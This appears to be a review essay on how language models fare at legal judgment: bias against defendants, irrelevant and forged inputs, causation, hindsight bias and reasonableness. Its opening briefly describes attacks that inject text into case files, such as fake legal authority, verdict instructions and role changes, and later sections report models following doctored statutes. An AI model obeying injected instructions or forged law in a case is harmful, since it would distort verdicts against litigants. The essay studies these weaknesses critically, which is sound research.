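The attacks in the last two columns add text to the input. This text may cite an invented legal authority, instruct the model to reach a particular verdict, give it a new role or imitate the format of an answer. The attacks belong to only two of the five types of irrelevant change, and there are no separate scores for gender, wealth or any other personal trait.

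The test counts an answer as changed if a single article enters or leaves the list, and the cases in the two collections behind it average about five articles each. An invariance of 6% therefore does not mean that 94% of defendants got a different verdict. The study also did not rerun the same cases without an attack, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the change.

The figures in the last column are even less reliable because they cover only the cases that the model got exactly right before the attack. For plain GPT-5.2, the published rates imply that this was about 2% of all cases. In the breakdown for LexGuard, one success rate of 50% comes from four cases.

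The results for material changes are more convincing, though some edits change several facts at once. In one bribery case, the researchers added a go-between, a benefit and a surrender to the police, so any of them could have caused a change in the answer. The paper's formula for "change alignment" also counts any change of answer after a material edit, even a change to the wrong article, so a model that acquitted after every edit would score perfectly. The percentages in the table use a stricter measure, which requires exactly the right set of articles.

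GPT-5.2 had more trouble distinguishing similar offences. Given a group of articles that lawyers might confuse, it picked exactly the right ones 59% of the time. It rarely chose a similar article that didn't apply (6%) and much more often left out one that did (39%). The step-by-step prompt made this slightly worse.

### Bias or noise?

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, ran the largest test of personal traits. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments from the LEEC dataset and rewrote each one to cover 161 values of 65 traits, for a total of 177,100 versions. The traits describe the defendant or victim (such as sex, ethnicity, wealth and sexual orientation), the lawyers, prosecutor and judge, or the procedure (such as whether the court broadcast the trial). Sixteen models then sentenced the defendants.

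At a temperature of 0, the least random setting, changing a trait changed a model's output in more than 15% of cases on average. Hu and colleagues also give the figure as around 18%. Outputs changed more often at a temperature of 1.

A changed sentence is not necessarily a biased one. Suppose a model gives a man two months more than a woman in one case and two months less in the next. That is unfair to both defendants, but neither sex gains from it overall. Bias is a shift in a consistent direction, and to find it Hu and colleagues fitted a regression for each trait:

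ln(months in prison + 1) = effect of the trait + constant for the case + error

The constant accounts for whatever makes one case more serious than another, so the trait's effect comes only from comparing versions of the same case. Taking the logarithm stops a few very long sentences from dominating the result.

This left 96 effects to test for each model. At a significance threshold of 10%, nine or ten of them would look significant by luck alone, so Hu and colleagues checked whether each model had more significant effects than luck would produce. Of the fifteen models they tested at a temperature of 0, fourteen had more. The calculation assumes that the 96 tests are independent, which is doubtful because they all reuse the same cases, but the conclusion probably still holds given that fourteen of the fifteen models showed the same result.

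Many of the biases resemble those that earlier studies found in real courts. Models influenced by the defendant's sex generally gave women shorter sentences, and those influenced by household registration tended to give rural defendants longer ones. Wealth had a significant effect in ten of thirteen models, and the victim's age in only one. Sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments don't normally record, also affected some models' sentencing, so the models can't have learned all their biases from court records.

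These results don't show how many months a trait adds to a defendant's sentence. With about 1,100 cases in each comparison, even a small shift can be statistically significant. The models were also inaccurate overall, missing the real sentences by an average of about 65 months.

Models with less consistent output had fewer significant biases, and raising the temperature also reduced the number. Random variation makes a bias harder to detect but doesn't make the model fairer, since a rural defendant can still expect a longer sentence on average. More worryingly, the models whose sentences were closest to the courts' had more biases, as one would expect if they learn the courts' prejudices along with the law.

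Hu and colleagues found no sign that newer or larger models were fairer. However, most of the models they tested were small or medium-sized and were not reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. A reasoning model from DeepSeek did not do significantly better than the rest.

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026), a study of the order of evidence, is more encouraging about newer models. It used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. The researchers swapped the order of the passages and asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to rate the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. They compared each model's 720 ratings with those from an earlier experiment on Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people.

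Guilt ratings were higher when the incriminating passage came last, by about 1.5 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for the humans and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. This is bias rather than noise, because the shift has a consistent direction over hundreds of independent trials and the pattern of ratings barely changed at a lower temperature. Asking GPT-4o for a provisional rating halfway through also raised its final rating, whichever passage came first. GPT-5.2's final rating rose only when the incriminating passage came last. Telling the models to act as legal experts, to take their time or to be ready to justify their answers did not reliably remove these effects.

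Bias is harder to separate from noise in small studies. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested LLMs for two effects that psychologists have found in people. The "virtuous victim" effect is a tendency to think better of someone's character because another person has wronged them. The halo effect is a tendency to let one impressive quality, such as a prestigious job, influence unrelated judgments. For each effect, Liu wrote a short story, changed one detail and ran each version only ten times.

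| | Character of a woman whose iPad a classmate broke (9-point scale) | Damages against a prestigious company, compared with an ordinary one | Sentence for a doctor who stole, compared with a receptionist | Likelihood of a death sentence when the expert is from Ohio State, not Yale (10-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | +0.5 | 3.0 times | +0.67 years | +1.5 |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | +0.9 | 2.0 times | +0.17 years | +0.3 |
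| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | +1.4 | 1.6 times | −0.05 years | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.5 | 2.1 times | +1.07 years | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.7 | 2.0 times | No valid answer | No valid answer |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.9 | 3.1 times | −0.27 years | +0.1 |

The models generally showed weaker halo effects and a stronger victim effect than people did. The company's prestige influenced ChatGPT 5 Thinking, the reasoning version, less than ChatGPT 5 Instant, but the broken iPad and the expert's university influenced it more, so reasoning did not consistently reduce these effects.

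These comparisons are rough because the human figures come from several older studies with different materials, and the models' answers varied widely between runs. ChatGPT 5 Thinking's awards in the company case ranged from $8 million to $35 million, and Gemini's from $20 million to $325 million. When ten runs differ that much, a difference between two averages could be partly due to chance. The range matters more to a litigant than the halo effect, since rerunning the model could change the award by far more than a famous name would.

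### Immaterial facts and padding

*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) tested models on irrelevant facts that look as if they should matter, which are harder to dismiss than a name or a day of the week. It used US bankruptcy law, under which people can keep certain property up to dollar limits. The limits vary by state, and which state's limits apply depends on where the person lived during the 730 days before filing. Servantez and colleagues encoded these rules in a program that generates problems, works out the right answers and can add sentences that make no legal difference.

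One problem, about a married couple who moved from Arizona to Wisconsin, includes two details that don't affect what the couple can keep. One spouse goes back to Arizona for 28 days to take a boating course and rents a boat slip there. A savings account has a debtor's name on it, but the money belongs to a 14-year-old nephew. Other problems include people's opinions about the property or the exemptions, and these opinions have no legal force.

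The hardest task is to assign exemptions to each piece of property to protect as much as possible. The table gives the six reasoning models' scores on this task, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | No additions | Immaterial facts | Opinions | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| o3 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
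| o4-mini | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

With around 100 problems in each setting, differences of a few points mean little, such as the rise in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score when opinions were added to the immaterial facts. But o3's drop from the best score in the table to the worst is too large to be noise. The seven other models ranged from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dropped from 0.82 to 0.58 with both additions, to Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout, which dropped to zero.

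The same sentences lowered scores much less in easier tasks. When the models only had to match each item with the exemptions that could cover it, GPT-5's score fell from 0.82 to 0.78 and o3's did not fall. Servantez and colleagues conclude that the strongest models show little or no decline until the hardest task. That slightly understates the effect on o3, whose score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 when it was asked for the total value of the unprotected property. Weaker reasoning models had trouble even with the matching task, where opinions alone lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.76 to 0.53.

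A model may recognise the nephew's account as irrelevant when it has little else to do, but lose track of this during a long calculation. The scoring may also contribute, because a plan that protects the nephew's savings at the expense of the couple's own property could fail as a whole. The scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Either way, a model that ignores a distraction in a short question may not ignore it in a long case.

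People without lawyers are especially likely to include irrelevant material. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that 27% of US federal civil cases between 2000 and 2019 had at least one party who represented themselves, and that court staff often find the important facts of such filings buried in a rambling story. To imitate this, they took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law exams, and put 10 or 30 sentences of irrelevant scene-setting on each side of every question. In another version, they put two sentences of scene-setting between every sentence of the question. They also tested adding a typing error to every second, third or fourth word.

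Accuracy generally fell under both padding and typing errors, and the ranking of the models changed. The decline was not always steady, and sometimes the same change raised one model's accuracy and lowered another's. Lou and Shin present the experiment as a demonstration rather than firm evidence, which seems right, because it covers only three small models without step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) and 100 questions are too few to measure modest differences. But descriptions of scenery are about the easiest padding to ignore, and a real litigant's story would contain grievances and half-relevant events more like the boat slip.

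### Public opinion and false law

In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues studied whether public anger, which is unrelated to the facts of a case, affects the compensation that models award to Chinese workers. They collected 309,642 comments about working conditions from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and sorted them by topic and sentiment. Five models then decided 10,000 real labour disputes, with and without figures on how many comments a topic had attracted and how many were negative.

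| Model | Average award without opinion data | Average award with opinion data | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| farui-plus | 1.85 times the court's | 3.87 times the court's | 109% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.82 | 2.65 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.52 | 1.78 | 18% |
| ChatGLM-4 9B | 2.26 | 2.46 | 9% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 1.40 | 1.48 | 6% |

Xie and colleagues put more weight on other numbers. Their "inflation multiple" of 3.87 for farui-plus compares the model's award after it saw opinion data with the court's award, but even before seeing that data the model awarded nearly twice what the court did. They also calculate how much public opinion amplified each model's error, and get ratios between 62 and 560. The calculation divides by the model's original error, so a case the model first got almost exactly right can produce a very large ratio.

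Even the increases in the table may not be due to public opinion. The first prompt told the models to decide strictly by labour law. According to the paper, the opinion data then "replaced the original judicial context" in the prompt, so the models may have lost that instruction when they gained the comments. A few extreme awards may also dominate the averages. For workers in the lowest-skilled jobs, farui-plus's awards rose from 1.4 to 16.7 times the court's, but for service and sales workers they fell from 5.2 to 1.7 times. The study shows that these models were unstable, but it is weak evidence that public pressure sways them. All five are older, non-reasoning models.

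False statements of law have a much larger effect. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, such as whether a later regulation repeals an earlier one. Seven models answered them from memory, then with the real legal texts, and then with texts altered to point to a wrong answer, for example by changing the date a rule took effect or the area it covered. The prompt allowed the models to discount anything that looked incomplete or misleading.

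Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of questions correctly from memory, 97.5% with the real texts and 14% with the altered ones. Guessing among the four options would get about 25% right, so the altered texts were leading the model to the wrong answer. GPT-OSS 120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 62.6%, 92.5% and 13.4% under the same three conditions. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored highest with the altered texts, at 31.8%, but gained the least from the real ones.

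Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models and reasoning models are more inclined to rationalise false authority. A less damning explanation is that a model that reads legal texts well will follow a well-forged one more closely than a weaker reader would. It is also reasonable for a model to rely on the supplied text over what it learned in training, since laws change and the supplied version may be more recent. A lawyer given a statute with a doctored date would probably make the same mistake unless she checked the official source, which these models could not do. The experiment shows that a model's legal conclusion depends on the accuracy of the documents it receives, and that those documents still need checking when the model is more capable.

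### When an irrelevant trait is relevant

All of these tests depend on correctly judging which details are irrelevant. For certain traits, Hu and colleagues excluded some crimes from the comparison because Chinese law treats the trait as relevant to them. A defendant's occupation, for example, can be legally relevant to a charge of accepting bribes. If a model changed its answer when the defendant was a shopkeeper instead of an official, it might be applying the law correctly, but a test that included this crime would record a bias.

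A trait can also be irrelevant to guilt but relevant to the sentence. Chinese law treats offenders under 18 more leniently, so a model that ignored the defendant's age when sentencing would be wrong. *Which Changes Matter?* lists unrelated past behaviour as something a model should ignore and reoffending as something it should take into account. Either description could fit the same earlier conviction, depending on what it was for, how long ago it was and whether the court is deciding guilt or punishment.

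The law may also partly justify some of the halo effects. A doctor who steals from patients arguably abuses more trust than a receptionist who does, and many courts treat abuse of trust as a reason for a longer sentence. A jury can consider an expert's qualifications when weighing her evidence, although the difference between Yale and Ohio State hardly justifies a different view on a death sentence. The broken iPad scenario does not test a legal decision, since no court needs to rate the owner's moral character.

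Other traits are irrelevant in themselves but carry information about the case. In *LLMs on Trial*, the traits with the most bias included the level of the court and the measure used to hold or restrict the defendant before trial. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model may treat a higher court as a sign that the crime was serious. That inference would be sensible for someone guessing a sentence from incomplete information, but a judge who already has the facts would be counting the seriousness of the crime twice.

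The judge's traits are a cleaner test, because no sentencing law makes punishment depend on the judge's age or sex. These traits also affected the models' sentences. Hu and colleagues found slightly more bias from procedural traits than from traits of the crime and the people involved in it, and the judge's characteristics stood out among the procedural traits.

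## Do models hold defendants responsible for harm they did not cause?

Charlie's death is much harder for a model to set aside than the judge's age, which has nothing to do with how Charlie died and can safely be ignored. The death is the most serious fact in the file, and the verdict on Bob depends on it. But if Andy and Bob attacked independently, the death should not count against Andy. Three different mistakes could lead a model to count it against him.

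A model could mix up the two men and treat Bob's blow with the shovel as Andy's. It could keep them apart but conclude that Andy's bite caused the death. Or it could get both right and still judge the bite more harshly because a man died that morning. Any of these mistakes could turn a conviction for assault into one for murder, or add years to the sentence, so no one can tell from the verdict alone which one the model made. Researchers have mostly studied these mistakes separately, and some far more than others.

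### Telling the defendants apart

Most early work on legal judgment prediction used cases with a single defendant, so a model could not confuse one defendant with another. *Multi-Defendant Legal Judgment Prediction via Hierarchical Reasoning* (Lyu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a harder dataset, MultiLJP, of 23,717 Chinese criminal judgments covering 80,477 defendants. Eight annotators who had passed China's exam for legal professionals recorded the articles of law, charges and sentence for each defendant, and whether one defendant had helped another.

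Co-defendants received different sentences in 89% of the cases but faced different charges in only 27%. A model could therefore treat all the defendants in a case as one person and still get most of the charges right. Sentences are a stricter test of whether a model can distinguish between defendants, but they are also hard to predict for reasons unrelated to co-defendants.

Lyu and colleagues trained a system to work out the relationships between defendants before it chooses any charges. It has four steps:

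1. Read the facts and the names of all the defendants, and decide who helped whom.
2. For one defendant, pick out the circumstances that affect the sentence, such as a confession or a record of reoffending.
3. Use those answers to predict the articles of law, then the charges, then the sentence.
4. Predict the same three things in reverse order, and keep whichever version has the higher probability.

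They then removed parts of the system to see how much each one contributed.

| Version | Charges correct | Sentences correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 89.5% | 42.7% |
| Without the relationships | 86.8% | 37.8% |
| Without the sentencing circumstances | 86.0% | 32.7% |
| Without the reverse predictions | 83.5% | 37.4% |
| Without any of these steps | 81.5% | 33.7% |

Working out who helped whom adds less than three points to the accuracy on charges, and the reverse predictions add six. When Lyu and colleagues gave the system the annotators' labels for relationships and sentencing circumstances, its accuracy on charges rose by only one more point, to 90.6%. The gain was larger on a measure that gives rare charges the same weight as common ones. Still, most of the remaining mistakes must have another source. Lyu and colleagues mention the difficulty of distinguishing similar charges,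 such as intentional injury and intentional homicide, and a court might have to choose between those two in Andy's case.

An example from Lyu and colleagues shows why a model has to consider more than each defendant's own acts. Defendant A argued with someone at an entertainment venue, fetched defendant B, and followed the victim to the entrance, where B punched and kicked the victim. The court convicted both men of "picking quarrels and provoking troubles" and sentenced A, who threw no punches, to 15 months and B to 11. An older system predicted B's charge correctly but labelled A a thief. Lyu and colleagues attribute that error to the description of A following the victim. Their own system recorded that A had B's help and predicted both charges correctly. A model that counted only a defendant's own blows would be wrong about A, though it would be right about Andy if he acted independently.

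Newer general-purpose models can attempt this task without special training. Yu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning*, tested nine of them on 300 cases from MultiLJP and 300 single-defendant cases from another Chinese dataset. The table shows four of the five reasoning models they tested, along with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The scores for charges are F1 scores, which penalise both missing and wrong charges, and Yu and colleagues gave extra weight to cases with more defendants. These scores aren't comparable with the accuracy figures above.

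| Model | Charges, one defendant | Charges, several | Sentences, one defendant | Sentences, several |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 85% | 52% | 35% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 90% | 86% | 48% | 36% |
| o1-preview | 94% | 84% | 48% | 28% |
| o1-mini | 90% | 70% | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 85% | 37% | 23% |

Every model did worse with several defendants, but the number of defendants may not fully explain the drop. On another collection of multi-defendant cases, DeepSeek-R1 scored 92% for charges, much closer to its score with one defendant. Its accuracy on sentences was low in both multi-defendant collections, at 34% and 35%.

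Reasoning models scored about the same on charges as non-reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.5 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company, while o1-preview scored slightly lower than GPT-4o. With only 300 cases, gaps this small could be due to chance. The newest of the nine models is nearly two years old, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

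A low score doesn't show how often a model charged one person with another's act. Yu and colleagues examined 30 of the sentences DeepSeek-R1 got wrong on MultiLJP and found that 60% were too long and 40% too short. In a sample that small, the split isn't clear evidence that the model is too harsh. They found that the model confused crimes, applied outdated law, relied wrongly on similar cases, and exaggerated or overlooked sentencing factors, but they did not separately count errors where it confused defendants. Chen, Huang and colleagues address this more directly in Andy's case by measuring how much of a model's output score depends on what Bob did.

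### Deciding who caused the harm

After a model identifies Bob as the person who swung the shovel, it must still determine whether Andy caused the death. Most research on models' causal judgments compares them with ordinary people's judgments rather than with the law.

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 144 short stories from 20 papers on how people think about causes, and asked 25 people about each story whether a particular person or event had caused the outcome. They labelled about a third of the stories ambiguous because people were fairly evenly split on them. GPT-4 did best of the models, but its answers (yes, no or ambiguous) matched people's on only 43% of the stories, compared with about 33% for guessing. On the stories where people mostly agreed, it was only modestly better than chance at telling "yes" stories from "no" stories.

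Those scores are outdated because the models date from 2023 or earlier, but the stories still show what agreeing with people involves. In one, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who has no permission to get on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. Both children contributed equally, but people tend to say that Billy caused the horse to break. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are more likely to call someone "the cause" if he broke a norm.

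A court would treat these questions separately. The horse would have held if either child had stayed off, so both children are but-for causes, and Billy's disobedience is relevant to whether he was at fault. Courts and ordinary people would probably single out the same child here, but they can disagree when the broken rule has nothing to do with the harm. Suppose a careful driver whose licence expired last week hits a child who runs into the road. The accident would have happened even with a valid licence, so the lapse didn't cause it, but it might still make people more likely to name the driver as the cause.

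Andy broke a much more serious norm when he chased a man with an axe. A model that shared people's tendency could be more likely to identify him as the cause of Charlie's death, although how wrong the chase was does not affect whether the bite was fatal. A model that agrees closely with people could therefore depart from the law. Nie and colleagues chose "agreement" over "accuracy" to avoid implying that more agreement is necessarily better.

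But people's intuitions sometimes agree with the law. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) list several other influences on causal judgment in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*. People are more likely to blame an act than a failure to act, and they judge someone more harshly if he foresaw the harm and went ahead anyway. When several events lead to an outcome, they often pick a later one as the cause. A model with this tendency might clear Andy because Bob's blow came last. The law would usually clear him too, but because Bob struck the blow freely and deliberately.

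Zhang and colleagues built HCR-Bench, a set of 1,093 stories, to test whether models reason about causes as people do. The stories concern whether one particular event caused another, which philosophers call token causation. An example is whether Fred's smoking caused his lung cancer, as opposed to whether smoking causes lung cancer in general. Courts nearly always need to answer questions of token causation.

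The benchmark uses a formal definition of cause, from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, that improves on the but-for test. The but-for test fails when a second cause would have produced the same harm. Suppose Andy had poisoned Charlie's breakfast, but Bob killed Charlie with the shovel before the poison could work. Removing only the poison or only the shovel would not have saved Charlie, so under the but-for test neither man caused his death. Halpern and Pearl's definition allows some of the actual facts to stay fixed while a suspected cause changes. If we keep the fact that the poison never took effect and remove the shovel, Charlie lives. Bob therefore caused the death, as any court would find.

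Zhang and colleagues combine this definition with the psychological findings. In one of their stories, Janet's job is to oil a factory's machines. Kate works in human resources and knows how to oil them, but it isn't her responsibility. One day Janet forgets to oil one. Kate notices and does nothing, and the machine breaks down. Did Kate's failure to oil the machine cause the breakdown?

The correct answer in the benchmark, which comes from experiments on people, is that Kate caused the machine to stop working by not oiling it. The system that Zhang and colleagues propose reaches this answer by recording that the machine would have kept working if Kate had oiled it, recording that her inaction was deliberate, and then applying a rule that an intended act or omission of this kind counts as a cause. They report that this method consistently brings models closer to human judgments.

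"Yes" is a reasonable answer to the question about causation, because Kate's inaction passes the but-for test. But it would be misleading about her liability, because she had no legal duty to act. If a lawyer asked a model trained on such stories whether Kate was "responsible", the answer might accurately reflect public opinion but be bad legal advice.

More recent work on responsibility is no closer to testing legal causation. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compares 19 model configurations with people on health-care cases, including some about kidney patients whose own behaviour may have contributed to their illness. Neither people nor models distinguished much between alcohol, drugs, smoking and poor diet. In most model families, letting a model reason before answering tended to raise the responsibility and fault scores it gave. Reasoning therefore may not make a model more lenient,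 but a patient's responsibility for his own illness is very different from a defendant's responsibility for someone else's death.

A literature search found no published test of whether models apply but-for and proximate cause correctly to legal problems, although one may exist. Yu and colleagues include a task called "Legal Reasoning Causality", on which o1-preview scored 96%, but it only tests whether a model can tell if an excerpt from a court's opinion relies on statistical evidence. *Which Changes Matter?* covers causation, but only as one of several elements in a single category.

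A simple, direct test could keep Andy's bite the same and change only how Charlie dies. The bite is a but-for cause if Charlie dies of an infection from it, but not if Bob's shovel kills him. Other versions could keep factual causation the same and change whether the next person in the chain acted deliberately. Harder cases, like *Wallace*, would need a range of acceptable answers.

### When a bad outcome makes the conduct look worse

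A model could avoid both mistakes and still be unfair to Andy. People have two well-known biases about decisions that turn out badly. Outcome bias is judging a decision as worse because of its result, even when the person who made it could not have known what would happen. Hindsight bias is thinking, once you know the result, that it was more predictable than it was.

Negligence law is especially vulnerable to these biases because a court nearly always learns about the harm before it decides whether the defendant was careless. Suppose Dana mops the entrance to her shop, puts out no warning sign and goes to the back room for ten minutes. Her conduct and her knowledge at the time are the same in every row below.

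| What happens next | Was Dana careless? | Civil claim | Criminal charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody comes in | Same answer in every row | None, because nobody is hurt | None |
| A customer slips and bruises her wrist | Same answer in every row | A small sum, if Dana was careless | None |
| A customer slips, hits her head and dies | Same answer in every row | A large sum, if Dana was careless | Possibly negligent homicide, if she was extremely careless |

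A model would show outcome bias if it rated Dana's carelessness at 40 out of 100 when nobody came in and 70 when the customer died. It would show hindsight bias if it put the chance of a serious fall at 2% in the first of those cases and 15% in the second. Hindsight bias can also raise the carelessness rating, since someone who thinks the fall was easy to predict will naturally think Dana should have prevented it.

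A fair test needs a separate question about carelessness. The death matters to damages and to any homicide charge, so a model that gave the same overall verdict in every row would be wrong. The description must also state how wet the floor was and how many customers were likely to come in. Otherwise, the fall is evidence that the floor was slippery, and a sensible judge would take it into account.

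In a 1988 experiment, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated a doctor's decision to operate less favourably when the patient died, even though the risk beforehand was the same. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who learn how an event turned out overestimate how likely that outcome had seemed. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, cites four experimental studies as evidence of this hindsight bias in jurors and judges.

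Early tests found hindsight bias in models too. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, using decisions a business manager might face. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning none. All 20 models scored above 0 for hindsight bias, from 0.12 for a very small Llama model to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The average was 0.33.

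Models from 2026 look much better on a different test. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A model first estimated how likely an outcome was without knowing what had happened. In a new conversation, Jhang told it the outcome and asked what it would have predicted, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside.

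GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no hindsight bias when Jhang told them to ignore the outcome. On average, they rated the outcome as slightly less likely than they had before learning it. After allowing for chance, the drop could be as small as 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang does not identify a cause and notes that noise in the original estimates could have contributed.

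Telling models to ignore the outcome seems to help a little. Without that instruction, estimates were 3.9 points higher for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting. The format of the answer could matter more. When Jhang asked Gemini, at the same setting, for five weighted estimates instead of one, the effect of knowing the outcome rose by more than four points. A lawyer who rephrased a question in a seemingly more careful way could bring back some of the bias.

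The two studies used different questions and measures, and neither involved a legal case, so they do not show that developers have solved the problem. Jhang also measured only probability estimates, and outcome bias can occur even when those estimates stay the same. A model might give the same 2% chance of a serious fall whether or not the customer died, and still call Dana more careless when the customer died.

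A search also found no experiments that give models the same negligent conduct with different outcomes. Liu lists hindsight bias among the biases that affect judges but does not test models for it. The gap is surprising because the experiment would be cheap and the results would apply to almost every accident case.

Models have one practical advantage over judges. Jhang cites research that distinguishes telling a model to ignore information from withholding it. A judge who has heard that the customer died can't forget it, but someone using a model can leave the death out of the prompt, ask whether Dana was careless, and deal with damages in a separate conversation. This works only if the conduct can be described without revealing the outcome. It would be difficult to describe Andy's chase without hinting at what happened to Charlie.

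### Anger and blame

A terrible outcome can also make people angry, and anger makes them more punitive. Jennifer Lerner and colleagues found in 1998 that angry people assigned more blame in legal-style cases, though less so when they expected to account for their decisions. Psychologists call anger incidental when it comes from something unrelated to the case.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tried to produce the same effect in models. They wrote short cases about drunk driving, medical errors, unsafe workplaces and similar wrongs. In one, Dave sells a used car that he knows has a hidden defect, and the buyer later pays $1,000 to repair it. The models rated, on a five-point scale, whether the person deserved blame and whether the punishment should be severe.

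Tak and colleagues induced anger in two ways. They either prompted the model to simulate an angry person or, without mentioning anger in the prompt, added a pattern associated with anger to the model's internal activations while it processed the case. For each method, they compared the model's ratings with its ratings in a neutral state.

The main model, Qwen3-4B, recommended more severe punishment when "angry", as people do. Results for other models varied. With the internal method, anger tended to increase blame and punishment when a model reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, the effect could shrink, disappear or reverse. The Olmo 3 models responded weakly or inconsistently to the angry prompt but strongly to the internal method.

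In this experiment, reasoning often made a model more susceptible to emotion. Tak and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model can rationalise the emotion it has been given. In an example about fear, the model reasoned that gambling had the better expected value but that the user wanted it to show fear, so it should avoid the gamble. That looks more like following an instruction than being afraid, and the angry prompt may work in the same way. The internal method avoids this objection, but ordinary chatbot users can't apply it.

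*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found similar effects on moral judgments in general. It tested seven models and found that positive emotions raised their ratings of how acceptable an action was, while negative emotions lowered them. On a set of questions about justice, the effect reversed the models' ranking of a reasonable and an unreasonable claim in up to 20% of cases. More capable models were less susceptible. Tak and colleagues tested mostly small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the effect on blame could also be weaker in the best current models.

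These experiments are most relevant to deliberate manipulation. A litigant who can write part of the prompt could try to make a model angry at the other side, much as a barrister might try with a jury. The effect of an ordinary case file is less clear. Without any instruction to be angry, photographs of Charlie's body might or might not affect a model's view of Andy's bite. A researcher could test this by describing the same bite with and without the photographs and asking only how serious the bite was.

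## Where the law asks what is reasonable, do models judge as ordinary people do?

Whether Dana was careless to leave her wet floor unmarked depends on what a reasonable person would have done in her place. This is the ordinary test for negligence, and it does not specify details such as how long a floor may stay wet without a sign. Criminal law uses similar tests. In most American states, someone who claims self-defence must have reasonably believed that he was in danger.

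Popular opinion has some authority over what is reasonable, though it can't settle whether Andy's bite killed Charlie. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, an early draft of a Duke University study by Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, gives two reasons for this. Laws that use a reasonableness standard govern ordinary people's behaviour, and ordinary people sit on the juries that decide whether someone behaved reasonably. A model whose judgment about Dana matches theirs therefore also matches the law to some extent. Posner and Saran's finding that sympathy swayed professional judges but not GPT-4o is less useful here, because the standard does not refer to judges' opinions.

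### Twenty-five reasonable amounts

In the 2026 version of the Duke study, Patel and colleagues asked for the "legally reasonable" amount of 25 things, such as the notice a landlord gives before entering a flat, the length of a traffic stop and the hours a 12-year-old can stay home alone. About 250 people answered, and another 250 gave the ideal amount instead. Twenty-six models from six companies, the newest from 2025, answered each question 20 times and had to give a number without any reasoning.

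Patel and colleagues compared the answers to each question in three ways. They tested whether people and models differed in how spread out their answers were, whether the overall distributions differed, and whether one side tended to give higher numbers. The last test uses this measure:

P(model's answer is higher) + ½ P(the answers are equal)

A value of 0.5 means that neither side tends to give higher answers. The spread differed significantly on 20 questions, the distribution on 23 and the direction on 19. But most differences in direction were modest, with the measure above 0.8 or below 0.2 on only four questions.

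The table shows some of the larger gaps. Half of the answers lie within the "spread" of the median.

| Question | People's median | Models' median | People's spread | Models' spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Wait for a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety features (%) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
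| Likelihood that a polluting company pollutes again (%) | 50 | 30 | 25 | 10 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that models generally track people's judgments and that no average is "wildly divergent". But the models' median answer on detention is nine times the human one, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The models may have been recalling the US immigration rule that normally gives the government 90 days to carry out a removal order.

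Nearly every model answered that 24 hours is reasonable notice for a landlord to give before entering a tenant's home. Patel and colleagues say this treats a flexible standard like a fixed rule. But California law already presumes that 24 hours is reasonable, so the models may have been reflecting such laws, which people who gave other answers may not have known about.

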